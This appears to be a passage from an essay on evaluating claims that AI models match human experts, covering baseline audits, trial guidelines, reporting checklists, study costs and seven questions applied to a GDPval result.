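The last sentence is the alternative comparison, which is a respectable finding. But the team can't call the essays "expert-level" or "PhD-level", since no expert did the task.

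Companies often have good evidence that a model has improved but present it as evidence of something else. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". The launch results reported by Newsroom America, however, compare GPT-6.2 Astra with other models. On a test of multistep professional work, for example, it beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. This supports the claim that the new model is better and cheaper than the previous one. A claim that it matches an industry's standards needs a comparison with the work of people in that industry or with a fixed standard that the industry recognises.

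### What published baselines leave out

Wei and colleagues based their review of 115 human baselines on recommendations from measurement theory and research on AI evaluation, and they turned those recommendations into a reporting checklist. McCaslin and colleagues cite the review on the fault of claiming that a model scores "above human average" without defining which humans.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit in another field, examined 101 papers that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about pictures. Just over half (52) had no human baseline, and another 28 percent gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one paper stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers.

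They then showed how much the missing details matter by giving people the same 960 questions under four sets of conditions. Of 20 models, 13 beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. Only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Whether most of the models outperform humans therefore depends on the conditions under which people answered.

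*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the most detailed recent advice, in 33 guidelines. It covers a different kind of study, in which researchers randomly give some people access to AI and measure how their work changes, so its rules on random assignment matter only for the second baseline, experts working with AI. Several of its other guidelines apply directly to expert baselines.

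Researchers should name a single main outcome before collecting data, and score the experts and the AI by the same criteria. They should report everyone they excluded and repeat the analysis with those people included. They should also disclose any support from a company whose model they are testing, including free access to it.

The guidelines suggest a minimum reliability of 0.70 for human grading. In the invented study, one philosopher's grades would have a reliability of 0.25, but the average grade from eight would reach 8 × 0.25 / (1 + 7 × 0.25) = 0.73.

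The guidelines also recommend that new claims meet a significance level of 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. The philosophy result would fail, because at that level its interval widens to 38 to 58 percent, which extends below the 40 percent limit. A study planned for the stricter level would need nearly twice as many judgments. For a first study of this kind, it seems more sensible to keep the usual level, publish the interval, and call the finding provisional until another team repeats it. The guidelines allow this, since they favor grades of evidence over a simple pass or fail. By their own account, nobody has yet checked whether following them improves research.

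A report on an expert baseline should include:

- the claim in one sentence, with the model's exact version, its settings and the test date
- who the writers were, how the team found them, what it paid them, and how many it invited, recruited and lost
- the brief, and the time, tools and help each side had
- how many pieces each side produced and who chose between them
- how the team kept AI out of the human work
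- who the judges were, how well they agreed, and how often they guessed the source
- the main measure, margin and planned analysis, with every departure from the plan
- wins, ties and losses as plain counts, with an interval that allows for repeated judges, prompts and authors
- every exclusion, and the result without it
- who paid, and who could have stopped publication
- where other researchers can get the judgments, the instructions and, if the writers agree, the essays.

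### Cost and delay

The obvious objection is that nobody will run these studies. The philosophy study would cost $297,000 and take at least six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the model tested would be several versions old by the time the results came out. The trial guidelines acknowledge that AI systems change too fast for traditional experiments to keep up.

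But most of the money and time goes into the human essays, which the team can reuse. Testing a second model against the same 64 philosophers requires new model essays and new judgments, which would cost about $61,000, plus perhaps $10,000 for staff. The total is about a quarter of the original cost, and the judging could take a month. Kang and colleagues plan to release their participants' 35,136 answers. Philosophy has nothing similar yet, and essays are harder to share than answers to picture questions because a published essay can end up in the next model's training data. An independent group could hold the essays and run the comparisons.

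Developers could also share a panel of judges. If three companies each entered one model in the philosophy study, each would pay about $41,000 for its own model's essays and main judgments, plus $85,000 for a third of everything else. Each company would therefore pay about $127,000 instead of $297,000. The results would also be comparable, because all three models would face the same people and the same standards. Philosophers seem willing to take part in joint projects of this kind. The AI Philosophy Competition announced a dozen judges, with more to come, and all of them agreed to read essays written mainly by AI.

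Neither reply helps a small team with a new model and a launch next week. That team can make a smaller claim at no cost, such as that its model beat the previous one or that three ethicists liked four of its essays, and leave out the comparison with experts until somebody has made it. It's reasonable to skip a baseline because it is too expensive, but the team then has no evidence of what the baseline would have found.

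### Seven questions for someone else's claim

OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with a score of 84.9 percent on GDPval, its comparison of models with professionals. This score is one of the better-supported claims of the year, so it is a fair test for these questions. A reader can ask them in order and stop if the answer to the second is no.

1. **Which people does the claim mention?** Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, though OpenAI has not shown that they are the best in their fields.

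2. **Did those people do the same task?** Yes, a professional had done every task.

3. **Which side did the conditions favour?** Probably both, in different ways. The professionals had written the tasks themselves, while the detailed requests suited the model.

4. **Who judged, and could they tell?** Other professionals from the same occupation, who may sometimes have recognised a model by its habits.

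5. **What does the number count?** The row in OpenAI's table reads "wins or ties". If every success were a tie, counting ties as half would give only 42 percent. The model is ahead if it won outright more often than it lost, which means in more than 15.1 percent of comparisons. That is very likely, but the single figure doesn't show it.

6. **How far could chance move it?** If OpenAI again used 220 tasks, and verdicts on the same task tended to agree, the error could be nearly 5 points either way. That can't threaten the main finding. It does make the ranking of OpenAI's own models doubtful, since GPT-5.4 scored 83.0 percent and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3.

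7. **What is the largest claim the evidence supports?** "On clearly specified tasks from 44 occupations, professionals rated GPT-5.5's work as good as or better than an experienced colleague's in about 85 percent of comparisons." Anyone who wants to say the same about philosophy essays or short stories has to commission some.
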